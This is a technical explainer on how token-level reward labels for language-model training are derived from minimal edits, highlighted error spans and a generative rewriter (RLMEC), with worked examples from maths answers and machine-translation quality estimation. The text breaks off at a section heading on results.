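# Token-level labels from minimal edits and highlighted spans

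## Token labels and the ways to get them without marking every token

A token label is a judgement of one token in a language model's writing. It can be a word (good, bad or neutral) or a number, and a training algorithm uses it to make that token more or less likely in future. Researchers want such labels because feedback usually applies to a whole response. Judging tokens one at a time is slow, so researchers mostly derive the labels from feedback that takes less work to give, such as a corrected copy of the response or a highlighted phrase.

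### Tokens, policy models and rewards

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens is about 75 English words, so a 500-token response is about 375 words. The model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and samples the next token from those probabilities.

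The model in training goes by the name of policy model. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action; here the action is the next token. Developers often train the policy model against a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The reward model in turn learns from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a person's or a model's verdict on which is better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives the standard recipe. If the better response scores r₁ and the worse one r₂, the probability that a judge prefers the better one is

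P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

and training adjusts the reward model to raise this probability across the dataset. Scores of 2 and 1, for instance, give P = 0.73. Each response gets a single score, its sequence-level reward.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses such scores to update the policy model. For every token of a response, it estimates an advantage A, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, within a limit. If ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, if a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, the objective stops favouring an increase once the probability reaches 0.12.

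### One score for many tokens

Suppose a box holds 12 eggs, and the prompt asks how many eggs remain after someone with 3 boxes sells 10 eggs. The policy model writes, "3 boxes hold 38 eggs. Selling 10 leaves 28." The right numbers are 36 and 26. The response has eleven tokens if each word, number and full stop counts as one, and a reward model might give the whole response a score of −1.

In the usual set-up, which *TLCR* (2024) gives as a formula, the last token receives that −1 and every earlier token receives zero, so the reward does not single out 38. PPO spreads the score backwards using a value function, another network that estimates at each token what the final reward will be, but it also learns only from final scores. Algorithms without a value function, as Lambert explains, give every token of the response the same advantage, so "boxes" and "hold" lose probability along with 38.

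Some of this averages out over many responses, since "boxes" appears in right answers as well as wrong ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, calls equal credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses. But responses have grown longer, and Zhang gives a range from about 500 tokens for a school maths problem to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics.

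An ordinary reward model can't supply reliable token labels, because its scores partway through a response are close to noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured how often reward models pick the better response of a pair. One built on Qwen3 4B was right 90.3% of the time when it scored the full responses, but only 50.4%, about chance, when it scored the first half of each. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since the deciding fault may be in the second half. But a modified training loss raised the half-response accuracy to 78.1%, so the standard training method leaves much of the information in the first half unused.

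The remaining option is to judge each token by hand. At three seconds per token, a 500-token response takes 25 minutes. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to false statements in users' questions, rejected annotating entire responses as too slow and too mentally demanding, and had annotators highlight phrases in selected lines instead. Many of the 500 judgments would also be uninformative because, as Nikulkov remarks, most tokens in a typical response are filler. In the egg answer, for example, it is hard to see what a judge could say about "hold" except that it fits.

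There are four ways to get token labels without having an annotator mark every token. First, a person or a language model can correct the response with as few changes as possible, and a program then labels the tokens that changed. Second, people or language models can highlight the faulty spans, and the tokens inside each span receive its label. Third, a model can assign a score to each word or token. Fourth, errors can be inserted into correct text, so their positions are already known.

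### Reading labels off an edit

Comparing the two responses in a preference pair usually doesn't show which tokens are wrong, because independently written answers differ almost everywhere. If the egg answer were compared with "A dozen per box makes 36, so 26 remain", nearly every token in it would count as changed. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) points out that people also struggle to compare such pairs when each response is good in some places and bad in others. The paper instead uses a minimal edit of the worse response, which keeps most of the text and changes only what needs repair. In the egg answer, the edit changes 38 to 36 and 28 to 26.

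A program then has to find the changes. It uses the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance after the Soviet mathematician who introduced it in 1965: the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of the original and the first j tokens of the corrected text. Against an empty sequence the distance is just the length, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of these:

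- D(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes the original's token i;
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts the corrected text's token j;
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, which pairs the two tokens, with c = 0 if they are identical and c = 1 if one replaces the other.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same recurrence to score a whole response by its distance from a target text. Labeling tokens requires the path through the table as well as the final number. Here is the corner of the table for the first five tokens, with the original down the side and the correction along the top.

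| | (empty) | 3 | boxes | hold | 36 | eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| boxes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| hold | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 38 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| eggs | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first three tokens match, so the diagonal stays at 0. Where 38 meets 36, ending on a deletion or an insertion would give 1 + 1 = 2, while a substitution gives 0 + 1 = 1, so the program keeps the 1. The tokens from "eggs" through "leaves" match, so the diagonal stays at 1. A second substitution, where 28 meets 26, raises it to 2, and the closing full stops match, so the distance between the two texts is 2. To recover the edits, the program walks back from the last cell, following the choice that produced each value. It passes nine matches and two substitutions. For two 500-token texts, the table has about 250,000 cells,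 which a computer can fill quickly.

In *TLCR*, a token of the original is negative if the edit path deletes or replaces it, and a token of the corrected text is positive if the path inserts it or uses it as a replacement. All other tokens are neutral. So 38 and 28 are negative, 36 and 26 are positive, and the remaining nine tokens of each text are neutral. Written as −1, +1 and 0, these labels can serve as rewards for the individual tokens. *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (2024) uses the same alignment algorithm to find replaced and added tokens.

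A neutral label says little about a token's quality, because an editor may leave a token alone when it is right, when it is harmless, or when they miss its fault. Negative labels can also be wrong. If an editor replaces "hold" with "contain" only out of preference, an acceptable word is labeled negative. The rule assumes that editors change every faulty token and no others, so its labels are only as reliable as that assumption.

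### Three labellings of the same eleven tokens

Even with a faultless editor, other ways of judging the egg answer give different labels.

| Source of the labels | Negative tokens | Number (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | 38, 28 | 2 |
| First mistake only | 38 | 1 |
| Highlighted sentence | 3, boxes, hold, 38, eggs, full stop | 6 |

The edit and the first-mistake judgement label 28 differently. It is a consequential error, meaning a wrong answer correctly derived from an earlier mistake. It is plainly bad for a reader who wants to know how many eggs are left, but less clearly bad for training, because the policy model had already written 38, and 38 − 10 is 28. A −1 on 28 lowers the probability of a correct subtraction. The +1 on 26 doesn't have this problem, because 26 follows 36 in the corrected text.

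An editor who corrects 38 must also correct 28, or the text will contradict itself. Labels from edits and from first-mistake judgements agree where later tokens do not depend on the mistake. For example, one of Nikulkov's test responses lists the Fibonacci numbers as 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34. The 10 should be 8, but the numbers after it are correct, so both would mark only the 10.

A person with a highlighter may well mark the whole of "3 boxes hold 38 eggs." This labels five correct tokens as negative and misses the "28" in the other sentence. If the highlight covers both sentences, all eleven tokens become negative and the labels hold no more information than the sequence-level −1. Wide spans are useful for faults such as a rude tone or a muddled argument, which can't be traced to a single token. For these, a highlighted sentence may be as exact as a label can be.

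### Omissions, ties and word boundaries

One weakness of labels derived from edits, however careful the editor, is that they can fail to mark omissions in the original response. If the policy model had written "3 boxes hold eggs", the correction would insert "36", and every token of the original would match one in the correction and be labeled neutral. The omission would appear only as a positive label on "36" in the corrected text, so a method that trains only on the original response would learn nothing from it. One could instead label the token after the gap as negative. That is defensible here, because the model wrote "eggs" where "36" belonged. It works less well for a missing warning or step, which might have gone in any of several places.

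A subtler difficulty is that several alignments can tie for the least distance. Turning "string" into "align" letter by letter takes at least five edits, and *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for checking automatic transcriptions, counts ten ways to do it in five. Some ties don't affect the labels. In an example from *A Text-To-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* (2025), four words replace five words of a reference transcript, and any one of the five can count as the deletion. The rule above labels all five negative whichever one the program picks, because deleted and substituted tokens get the same label.

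Swapped tokens create a worse ambiguity. Suppose the response began "boxes 3 hold" and the editor changed it to "3 boxes hold". This takes two edits, and there are three ways to make them: substitute both tokens, delete "boxes" and reinsert it after "3", or delete "3" and reinsert it before "boxes". The negative label falls on both tokens in the first case, only on "boxes" in the second, and only on "3" in the third. A program that always takes the first path it finds will choose among these arbitrarily, depending on how it was coded. *Stringalign* suggests averaging over several optimal alignments, which would give tokens fractional negative labels. It also considers merging neighbouring edits into one, which cuts the ten alignments to four but no longer shows exactly what happened to each token.

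Labels on words also have to be converted to labels on tokens, because people edit and highlight words while the policy model learns on tokens. The conversion depends on the model, since models divide text differently. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) lists Llama 3 and OLMo 2 among the models that write a multi-digit number as one token, and Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral among those that write it digit by digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

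If each number is a single token, correcting 38 to 36 labels the whole number negative, even though the 3 was right. If each digit is a token, only the 8 is labeled negative. Writing 63 for 36 would then swap two tokens, and like other swaps, it could be corrected by three equally short edits.

Labels for words are commonly converted to token labels by giving every token in a word that word's label. *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation* (2024) does this with scores that a language model gives to the words of a search query. If a highlighted 38 is wrong only in its second digit and the model gives each digit its own token, this method marks the correct 3 as wrong along with the 8. Aligning the policy model's own tokens in the original and edited text avoids this, but it can mark unchanged words as changed, because capitals and spaces affect how text is split into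 tokens. If an editor turns "Selling 10" into "After selling 10", for example, "selling" may be marked as changed because its token may differ from the one for "Selling". A dataset meant for several models therefore needs its labels stored by character position, with a separate conversion to tokens for each model.

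## Translators correcting errors or marking them

Machine translation researchers were labelling single words as good or bad well before chat models existed. They wanted programs that could show an editor which words of a translation were probably wrong, a task called word-level quality estimation. Training such a program required translations with every word tagged OK or BAD, and researchers commonly took these tags from translators' corrections. Marking the wrong words directly takes less time than correcting them, and in 2020 a group in Heidelberg tested whether corrections or markings improve a translation model more.

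### OK and BAD tags from a corrected translation

Suppose a program translates the German sentence "Das alte Schloss hat keinen Garten." as "The old lock has garden." "Schloss" can mean a lock or a castle, and the translation also omits "no". A translator corrects this to "The old castle has no garden." This is called post-editing. Software then aligns the two versions by edit distance, as in the egg example, and tags deleted or replaced words BAD and all others OK, so only "lock" is tagged BAD here.

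Quality estimation also tags the gaps between words, to catch omissions such as the missing "no". *Quality Estimation without Human-labeled Data* (2021) defines T + 1 gaps for a translation of T words, including one before the first word and one after the last. A gap is BAD if the translator inserted anything there. The example has six words, counting the full stop, and so seven gaps. The gap between "has" and "garden" is BAD because the translator inserted "no" there.

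Words in the source sentence get tags too. A second program links each source word to its counterpart in the translation, and the source word is tagged BAD if it has no counterpart or if the translator removed it. "Schloss" and "keinen" are therefore both BAD, although the machine mistranslated one and skipped the other. *Extending Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Assistance* (2022) argues that an editor who sees only BAD can't tell whether to replace a word or insert one.

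*MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of this kind for eleven language pairs, with up to 10,000 translations per pair, mostly of Wikipedia sentences. In the English–German training data, 16% of the tags on the German side are BAD, and 94% of the sentences have at least one BAD tag. For English–Chinese, the figures are 31% and 99.8%. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, reuses the Nepali, Sinhala and Estonian translations unchanged.

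Other translators rated the same translations from 0 to 100 without seeing the corrections, so the dataset also shows how closely the amount of editing matches rated quality. In one Chinese translation, a man in a cage enjoys rubbing the rusted "pub" because "bars" was mistranslated. Fixing it took little editing, but the raters gave it 33. In another, the editor made as many edits as the sentence has words, yet the raters gave the unedited translation 73 because it was literal but kept the meaning. The correlation between the amount of editing and rated quality ranged from −0.76 for Romanian–English to only −0.14 for English–Japanese. A BAD tag therefore records that a translator changed a word, but is weak evidence of how much the word mattered.

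### Ten annotators and thirty TED talks

Before 2020, researchers had only simulated marking, by comparing machine translations with independent human ones and treating the mismatches as errors. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, ran the first study with human marking. They recruited ten native German speakers with advanced English, eight of them students of translation or interpreting and two of computational linguistics. Working on English–German machine translations of sentences from 30 TED talks, each annotator corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two modes for a further 100. The study repeated a few extra sentences to test whether annotators agreed with each other and with themselves.

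The software logged clicks, keystrokes and the time spent on each sentence, excluding breaks. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. A statistical model that accounted for differences between annotators, talks and sentence lengths estimated a difference of 42 seconds per sentence. Together, these figures imply roughly 10 seconds for marking and a little over 50 for correcting. Correcting took 0.6 actions per character and marking took 0.03. The reduction in effort is described as "several orders of magnitude" in the paper's conclusion, which is more than its measurements support. Everyone corrected first and marked second, so practice may explain some of the difference in time, but hardly a factor of five.

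When annotators could choose between correcting errors and marking them, they chose marking for 62% of the sentences, but 60% of the annotators said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting. Their most common policy was to correct when words were missing or in the wrong order, because they couldn't show either by marking.

Correcting also led people to change words that were fine. Annotators corrected more than twice as many words as they marked, and they left 26% of sentences unmarked but only 0.3% unedited. For "It was a thick forest", the machine translation was "Es war ein dicker Wald", which only needed "dicker" changed to "dichter" (dense). One annotator instead wrote "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald", so the tagging rule also labels "war" and "ein" BAD. In another case, the editor missed a real error and left in "Caboano", a garbled version of the program name cadnano.

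Later work has found the same excess. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021) had annotators mark errors in Romanian–English and Estonian–English translations, and the annotators marked considerably fewer tokens than the MLQE-PE tags do on the same data. Language models also over-edit. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 repair translations that were already mostly correct. The model rewrote 99.5% of the documents, and still rewrote about 98% when the prompt demanded minimal edits.

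Annotators were less consistent when marking errors than when correcting them. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for markings. When annotators saw the same sentence again, their agreement with their own earlier work was 0.82 for corrections and 0.52 for markings. Kreutzer and colleagues computed these figures from the share of words each person marked or changed in a sentence, so two annotators who marked entirely different words could count as agreeing. The figures therefore don't show how well annotators agreed on which words to mark or change, which is what token labels depend on.

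### Training on the markings

The model that had produced the translations then learned from the feedback. For a source sentence x and its machine translation ŷ, training on markings maximises

L(θ) = Σₜ δₜ log p_θ(ŷₜ | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₜ₋₁),

summed over all the annotated sentences. Here p_θ is the probability that the model gives to token t after the tokens before it, and δₜ is the token's label as a number: −0.5 if the annotator marked the token and +0.5 otherwise. An earlier scheme used 0 and 1, which rewards the unmarked tokens and simply ignores the marked ones.

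If an annotator marks "lock" in the castle example, training lowers the probability of "lock" and raises that of the other five tokens. One of those five is "garden", which becomes more likely to follow "has". The labels don't mark the missing "no", and training makes the model more likely to leave it out again.

When trained on corrections, the model learned to give a higher probability to every token of the corrected translation, including tokens the annotator had not changed. The experiment therefore compares token labels with corrected text, not two sources of token labels.

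Training used about 1,040 sentences of each kind, and testing used another 1,043. TER is the number of edits per 100 words needed to turn the model's output into an independent human translation, so lower is better. BLEU and METEOR measure overlap with that translation, so higher is better.

| Training data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
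| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Markings, weights 0 and 1 | 57.5 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| Markings, weights −0.5 and +0.5 | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random markings | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| One weight per sentence, from corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One weight per sentence, from markings | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |

The model trained on markings matched the one trained on corrections on TER and BLEU and scored half a point lower on METEOR. Markings improved the model more per hour of work, since making all of them took about as much effort as making a fifth of the corrections. Three bilingual raters compared 120 translations from each model with the original model's and slightly favored corrections, judging 49% of the translations better than the original's, against 43% for markings.

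The last three rows give weaker support for token labels. Random markings, which contain no information about where the errors are, still gave 0.5 of the 1.2-point improvement in TER. When every token in a sentence had the same weight, based on the share of words marked, the model lost only 0.2 points. The experiment is good evidence that marking works as low-effort feedback, but only weak evidence that it helps to know which words the annotator marked.

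### A larger test of marked spans

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, studied the same question with almost thirty times as many translations per language pair. Their labels came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual competition between translation systems. Professional translators there mark each faulty span and give it a category and a severity, using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM).

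The 2020 objective has a flaw when δ is negative. As a marked token's probability falls towards zero, −0.5 log p grows without limit, so training keeps pushing down a token that the model has already stopped using. Zhang and colleagues instead minimise, for each marked span,

−w log(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the whole span, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This penalty vanishes as p approaches zero. The weight w is 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation.

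Because the penalty applies to the whole span, the model can reduce it by making whichever token is easiest to change less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a translation has "a blessing in disguise" where "adversity" was right, and the model writes "disguise" as two tokens, "dis" and "guise". "Guise" is the sensible continuation once "dis" is there, so only "dis" needs to become less likely. Tokens before the first marked span count as good examples. Unmarked tokens after it have no effect on training because they follow text the model should not have written.

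The main measure was MetricX, a model that estimates translation errors, where lower is better. On English–German, the span-based method scored 2.88, and a version given only whether each translation contained an error scored 3.16. On Chinese–English, the scores were 3.97 and 3.99, too close to show a difference. MetricX was trained on the same WMT annotations as the span-based method, which might favour that method, but the method also scored better on English–German under COMET, which was not trained on them.

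In an ablation on English–German, training on all tokens of the submitted translations gave an error score of 3.57. Leaving out the marked tokens gave 3.49, penalising the marked spans gave 3.33, and ignoring everything after the first marked span gave 2.94. This last change brought the largest improvement and needed only the position of the first error, but it made no difference on Chinese–English. Error positions can therefore be more useful than the 2020 results suggested, though not for every language pair. Going back to a log p term as the penalty on marked spans raised the error score for both pairs, to 3.48 on English–German and from 4.09 to 4.73 on Chinese–English.

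### Marking spans with a severity

MQM annotations are expensive because the annotators need training in its error categories and can cost twice as much per hour as other translators. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol, ESA, in *Error Span Annotation* (2024). Annotators mark each faulty span as minor or major, without a category, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. They can also mark omissions with a special tag, which the Heidelberg annotators had complained of lacking, but the tag does not record where the missing words belong.

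Kocmi and colleagues compared the protocols on English–German translations from 2023. The median paragraph took 29 seconds with ESA and 38 with MQM. The average of the annotators' medians was 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM. They had no timings for Direct Assessment, the older method in which annotators give only a score. ESA's ranking of systems was closer than Direct Assessment's to the ranking by WMT's own MQM annotators.

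Scores from two separate groups of ESA annotators had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for two groups using MQM. This somewhat overstates ESA's advantage, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in different orders. When the same people repeated the work two months later, ESA had a higher correlation than MQM on one measure (0.40 against 0.19) and a lower one on another (0.15 against 0.21).

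The spans were much less stable than the scores. One ESA group marked 0.45 spans per segment, the other 1.00, and WMT's original MQM annotators 3.37. Nearly all of the ESA spans (93%) overlapped with a WMT span, but they covered only 29% of the WMT spans. To check attention, the researchers also replaced part of some translations with random words. The ESA annotators marked these words only 56% of the time, and the MQM annotators 76%. If the spans are used as token labels, a marked word is probably wrong, but an unmarked word may be an error that the annotator missed.

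WMT has since adopted ESA on a large scale, using it for 14 of 16 language pairs in 2025 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Annotators took between 23 and 101 seconds per segment of around 100 words. The correlation between annotators' scores ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic, and neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted it. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian translations found unmarked non-existent words and correct passages marked as errors. In some segments, annotators had marked every word because the text was in the Latin alphabet rather than Cyrillic.

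WMT (2026) planned a contrastive form of ESA for 2026, using an annotation tool by Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) that can also show annotators errors a model has already marked. Kanojia and colleagues count 561,481 marked spans from 48 systems in the resulting release, split almost evenly between major and minor.

Even with more data, annotators still disagree about where errors are, as the 2020 study hinted. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared rounds of human MQM annotation and found that the marked spans overlapped with an F1 of at most 0.51, where 1 means the spans are identical. This disagreement may limit what a model can learn from the spans. In preliminary experiments for Cohere's translation model *North Small Translate* (2026), an error detector trained only on human labels barely improved on the baseline. The developers suspected inconsistent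 annotation and switched to spans marked by a strong language model.

Marking errors can also be the first step in correcting them. A 2024 pilot study, *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, gave a language model its own translations with the incorrect terms marked by people. The markings doubled the number of edits it made to those words, and nearly 70% of the edits were correct. WMT (2025) made this a competition in which systems receive a translation with its errors marked and must correct it with as few changes as possible.

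## A reward model trained to rewrite wrong solutions (RLMEC)

The Heidelberg annotators took about five times as long to correct a translation as to mark its errors. If a language model writes the corrections, most of that labour disappears, and the model's probabilities also provide a number for every token. Zhipeng Chen, Kun Zhou and colleagues took this approach in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (January 2024), which describes a method called Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint (RLMEC). They trained a small model to correct wrong solutions with as few changes as possible. The reward for each token of the original solution is the probability this model gives it. A reward model that writes text, and whose scores come from its writing, is called a generative reward model.

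### Training the rewriter

The policy model first answered a set of training questions, each with a reference solution (a worked answer known to be correct). Chen and colleagues collected its wrong answers and gave a sample of them to a teacher model, Anthropic's Claude 2, which had two tasks.

1. Find the first wrong step. A step ends at a full stop or question mark, and the teacher model returns the number of the first faulty one.
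2. Rewrite the solution so that it reaches the right answer, with minimal modifications.

For both tasks, the prompt contained the question, the reference solution, the wrong solution and a few human-written examples. The rewriting examples changed only a handful of tokens. The "constraint" in the method's name consists of these examples and the instruction to make minimal edits. The published algorithm has no step that rejects a rewrite with too many changes. Claude 2's rewrites were still much closer to the wrong solutions than the reference solutions were. Such instructions don't always work, since GPT-5.5 rewrote almost every document even when told to make minimal edits.

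A smaller model, the rewriter, then learned both tasks from Claude 2's answers. It started as a copy of the policy model, which has 7 or 13 billion parameters. Its rewrites reached the right answer about as often as Claude 2's and stayed slightly closer to the original solutions.

In the formal description, the rewriter also receives the number of the first wrong step as input. Neither the printed prompt nor the reward formula includes that number, so the task of locating the first wrong step seems to affect the rewards only through what the rewriter learned from training on it.

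### From probabilities to rewards

To score a solution, a program gives the rewriter the question, the reference solution and the policy model's solution, as if asking for a correction. But the rewriter doesn't write anything. The program feeds it the policy model's solution a second time, in the place where the correction would go, and records the probability P of each token given the tokens before it. A minimal rewrite copies nearly everything, so most tokens have a P close to 1. A token that the rewriter would replace has a low P. The reward is

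R = clip(P − 0.5, α, β),

where clip raises any value below α to α and lowers any value above β to β. For a wrong solution, α is −0.1 and β is 0. For a right one, α is 0 and β is 0.5.

This example uses the egg answer again, with "3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 10 = 26" as its reference solution. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | P | P − 0.5 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0 |
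| boxes | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0 |
| hold | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 38 | 0.03 | −0.47 | −0.1 |
| eggs | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0 |
| . | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Selling | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0 |
| leaves | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 28 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| . | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0 |

The thresholds make the rewards in a wrong solution almost two-valued. Any P above 0.5 gives 0, any P below 0.4 gives −0.1, and only values in the narrow range between them give something else. If the policy model had correctly written 36 and 26, the rewriter would have nothing to change, and every token would have a P near 1 and a reward near 0.5. Eleven nearly equal rewards are much like a sequence-level reward, so the token-level detail is mostly in the wrong solutions. The largest possible reward for a token in a right solution is also five times the size of the largest penalty for a token in a wrong one.

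Reading labels from probabilities avoids some problems with edit paths. There is no alignment, so there are no ties to break. An omission also leads to a penalty on the token that follows it. If the policy model had written "3 boxes hold eggs", the rewriter would assign "eggs" a low probability because 36 should follow "hold", and "eggs" would get the −0.1. Because the rewriter and the policy model are built on the same model, they divide text into the same tokens, so word labels don't need to be converted. Over-editing is still a weakness, because any acceptable word that the rewriter tends to replace has a low P and is wrongly penalized.

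These rewards take the place of the advantage A in PPO, without a value function to spread a final score backwards. The gradient that training follows is

∇J = Σⱼ ρⱼ Rⱼ ∇log p_θ(tⱼ | q, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁),

where q is the question, tⱼ is a token of the sampled solution, and ρⱼ is the same probability ratio as in PPO. RLMEC limits the multiplier ρR by the formula that PPO applies to ρA, with an ε of 0.3 for the 7B models and 0.4 for the 13B models.

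PPO, however, limits the objective, so the gradient drops to zero once a token's probability has moved far enough. RLMEC, as printed, limits the gradient's multiplier. For 38, with ε at 0.3, the multiplier never gets closer to zero than 0.7 × −0.1 = −0.07. Training therefore keeps pushing 38 down even when the policy model has almost stopped generating it, the same flaw as in the 2020 translation objective.

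### Imitating the corrected solution

A penalty on 38 makes every other continuation more likely, including 37 and "some". RLMEC adds a second part, the imitation term, to teach the policy model what it should have written. For this term, the rewriter writes out its correction, and the policy model learns to produce it from the question alone.

Edit distance enters the method only here, to pick out the tokens that the rewriter replaced or added. Those tokens have the weight γ, and all the others have the smaller weight φγ:

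wⱼ = γ if token j is new, and φγ if it is not.

The gradient of the imitation loss, which training minimises, is

∇L = −Σⱼ wⱼ ∇log p_θ(tⱼ | q, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁),

summed over the tokens of the rewritten solution. Suppose γ is 1 and φ is 0.1. In the egg answer, 36 and 26 then have a combined weight of 2 and the other nine tokens 0.9, so the two corrected numbers make up 69% of the total. With equal weights they would make up 18%.

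The rewriter was trained to compare a wrong solution with a right one, which is easier than solving the problem. Both parts of the method therefore need a reference solution for every training question. Exam datasets often include worked answers, and Chen and colleagues used about 118,000 maths problems and 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Requests for advice or a poem have no reference solution, and they did not test RLMEC on them.

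### Scoring a token that follows a mistake

In the egg answer, 28 is a consequential error, and the probability the rewriter would give it is hard to predict. The rewriter was trained to write corrected solutions, so the text before each token was always correct in training, but the text before 28 contains the wrong number 38. The reference solution makes 26 more likely. However, 28 is also made more likely because the rewriter copies most of the wrong solution in its prompt, and because 28 follows correctly from 38. The 0.45 in the table is a guess at the combined effect, and a slightly higher guess would remove the penalty altogether.

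The paper's worked example does not settle this, because the only mistake is at the very end, so no later tokens could depend on it. The question asks for the missing number in the series 1.25, 7.5, __, 270, 1620. The policy model correctly writes that each number is 6 times the previous one, then picks the wrong answer letter. PPO with a value function gave the correct early tokens lower rewards than the later ones, and Chen and colleagues argue that the rewriter's probabilities locate the mistake better.

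Later experiments suggest that a model often assigns high probability to an error that follows from earlier wrong text. In Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, a large Qwen3 model scores a small one's answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The small model had treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The large model's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misguided phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the text before it.

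*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured the effect by having a teacher model continue wrong solutions from different points. As the wrong part grew longer, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell from 82% to 29%, and the share that ended in the same wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. When the teacher was asked to list the errors instead, 73–81% of its flags were valid, however long the wrong part was. In *PIVOT* (2026), a teacher model's predictions after an early error were split between tokens such as "Wait", which begin a correction, and tokens such as "So", which continue the solution.

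RLMEC's rewriter sees the reference solution, which could make a difference. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested this with logic puzzles and competition maths in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They had a model score its own wrong solutions twice, once with the reference solution in the prompt and once with a reference solution to another problem. They checked whether the right reference changed the model's probabilities more just after the first error than in correct passages. Their measure is 0 if errors make no difference and 1 if the shift is one standard deviation above the solution's usual variation.

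| Prompt for Qwen3-1.7B | Logic puzzles | Easier maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The reference solution had almost no effect at the errors. A written critique that quoted the faulty sentences and explained them had a large effect, and it also lowered the probability of the wrong text. GPT-5.2 wrote its critiques from the same reference solution, so that solution already contained the necessary information. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that finding an error takes a search, which a model can do while writing but not while scoring. However, the critic has to be good. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence within five sentences of a known error in 57–67% of the solutions, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 20%.

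These results probably understate what RLMEC's rewriter can do, because it receives the whole wrong solution before it scores the first token, it was trained on exactly this comparison, and its solutions were short. Still, the experiment suggests an easy improvement, adding the number of the first wrong step to the scoring prompt. The formal description of the rewriting task already includes this number. Chen and colleagues measured how often the rewrites were right, but not how often the low-probability tokens were the faulty ones.

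If 28 does go unpenalized, the harm is small, because a policy model that learns to write 36 will rarely need to subtract 10 from 38. The imitation term also makes 26 more likely after 36. Failing to penalize 38 would be more serious, because the wrong solution would then have no penalty at the token where it went wrong.

### Results on exam questions and mathematics

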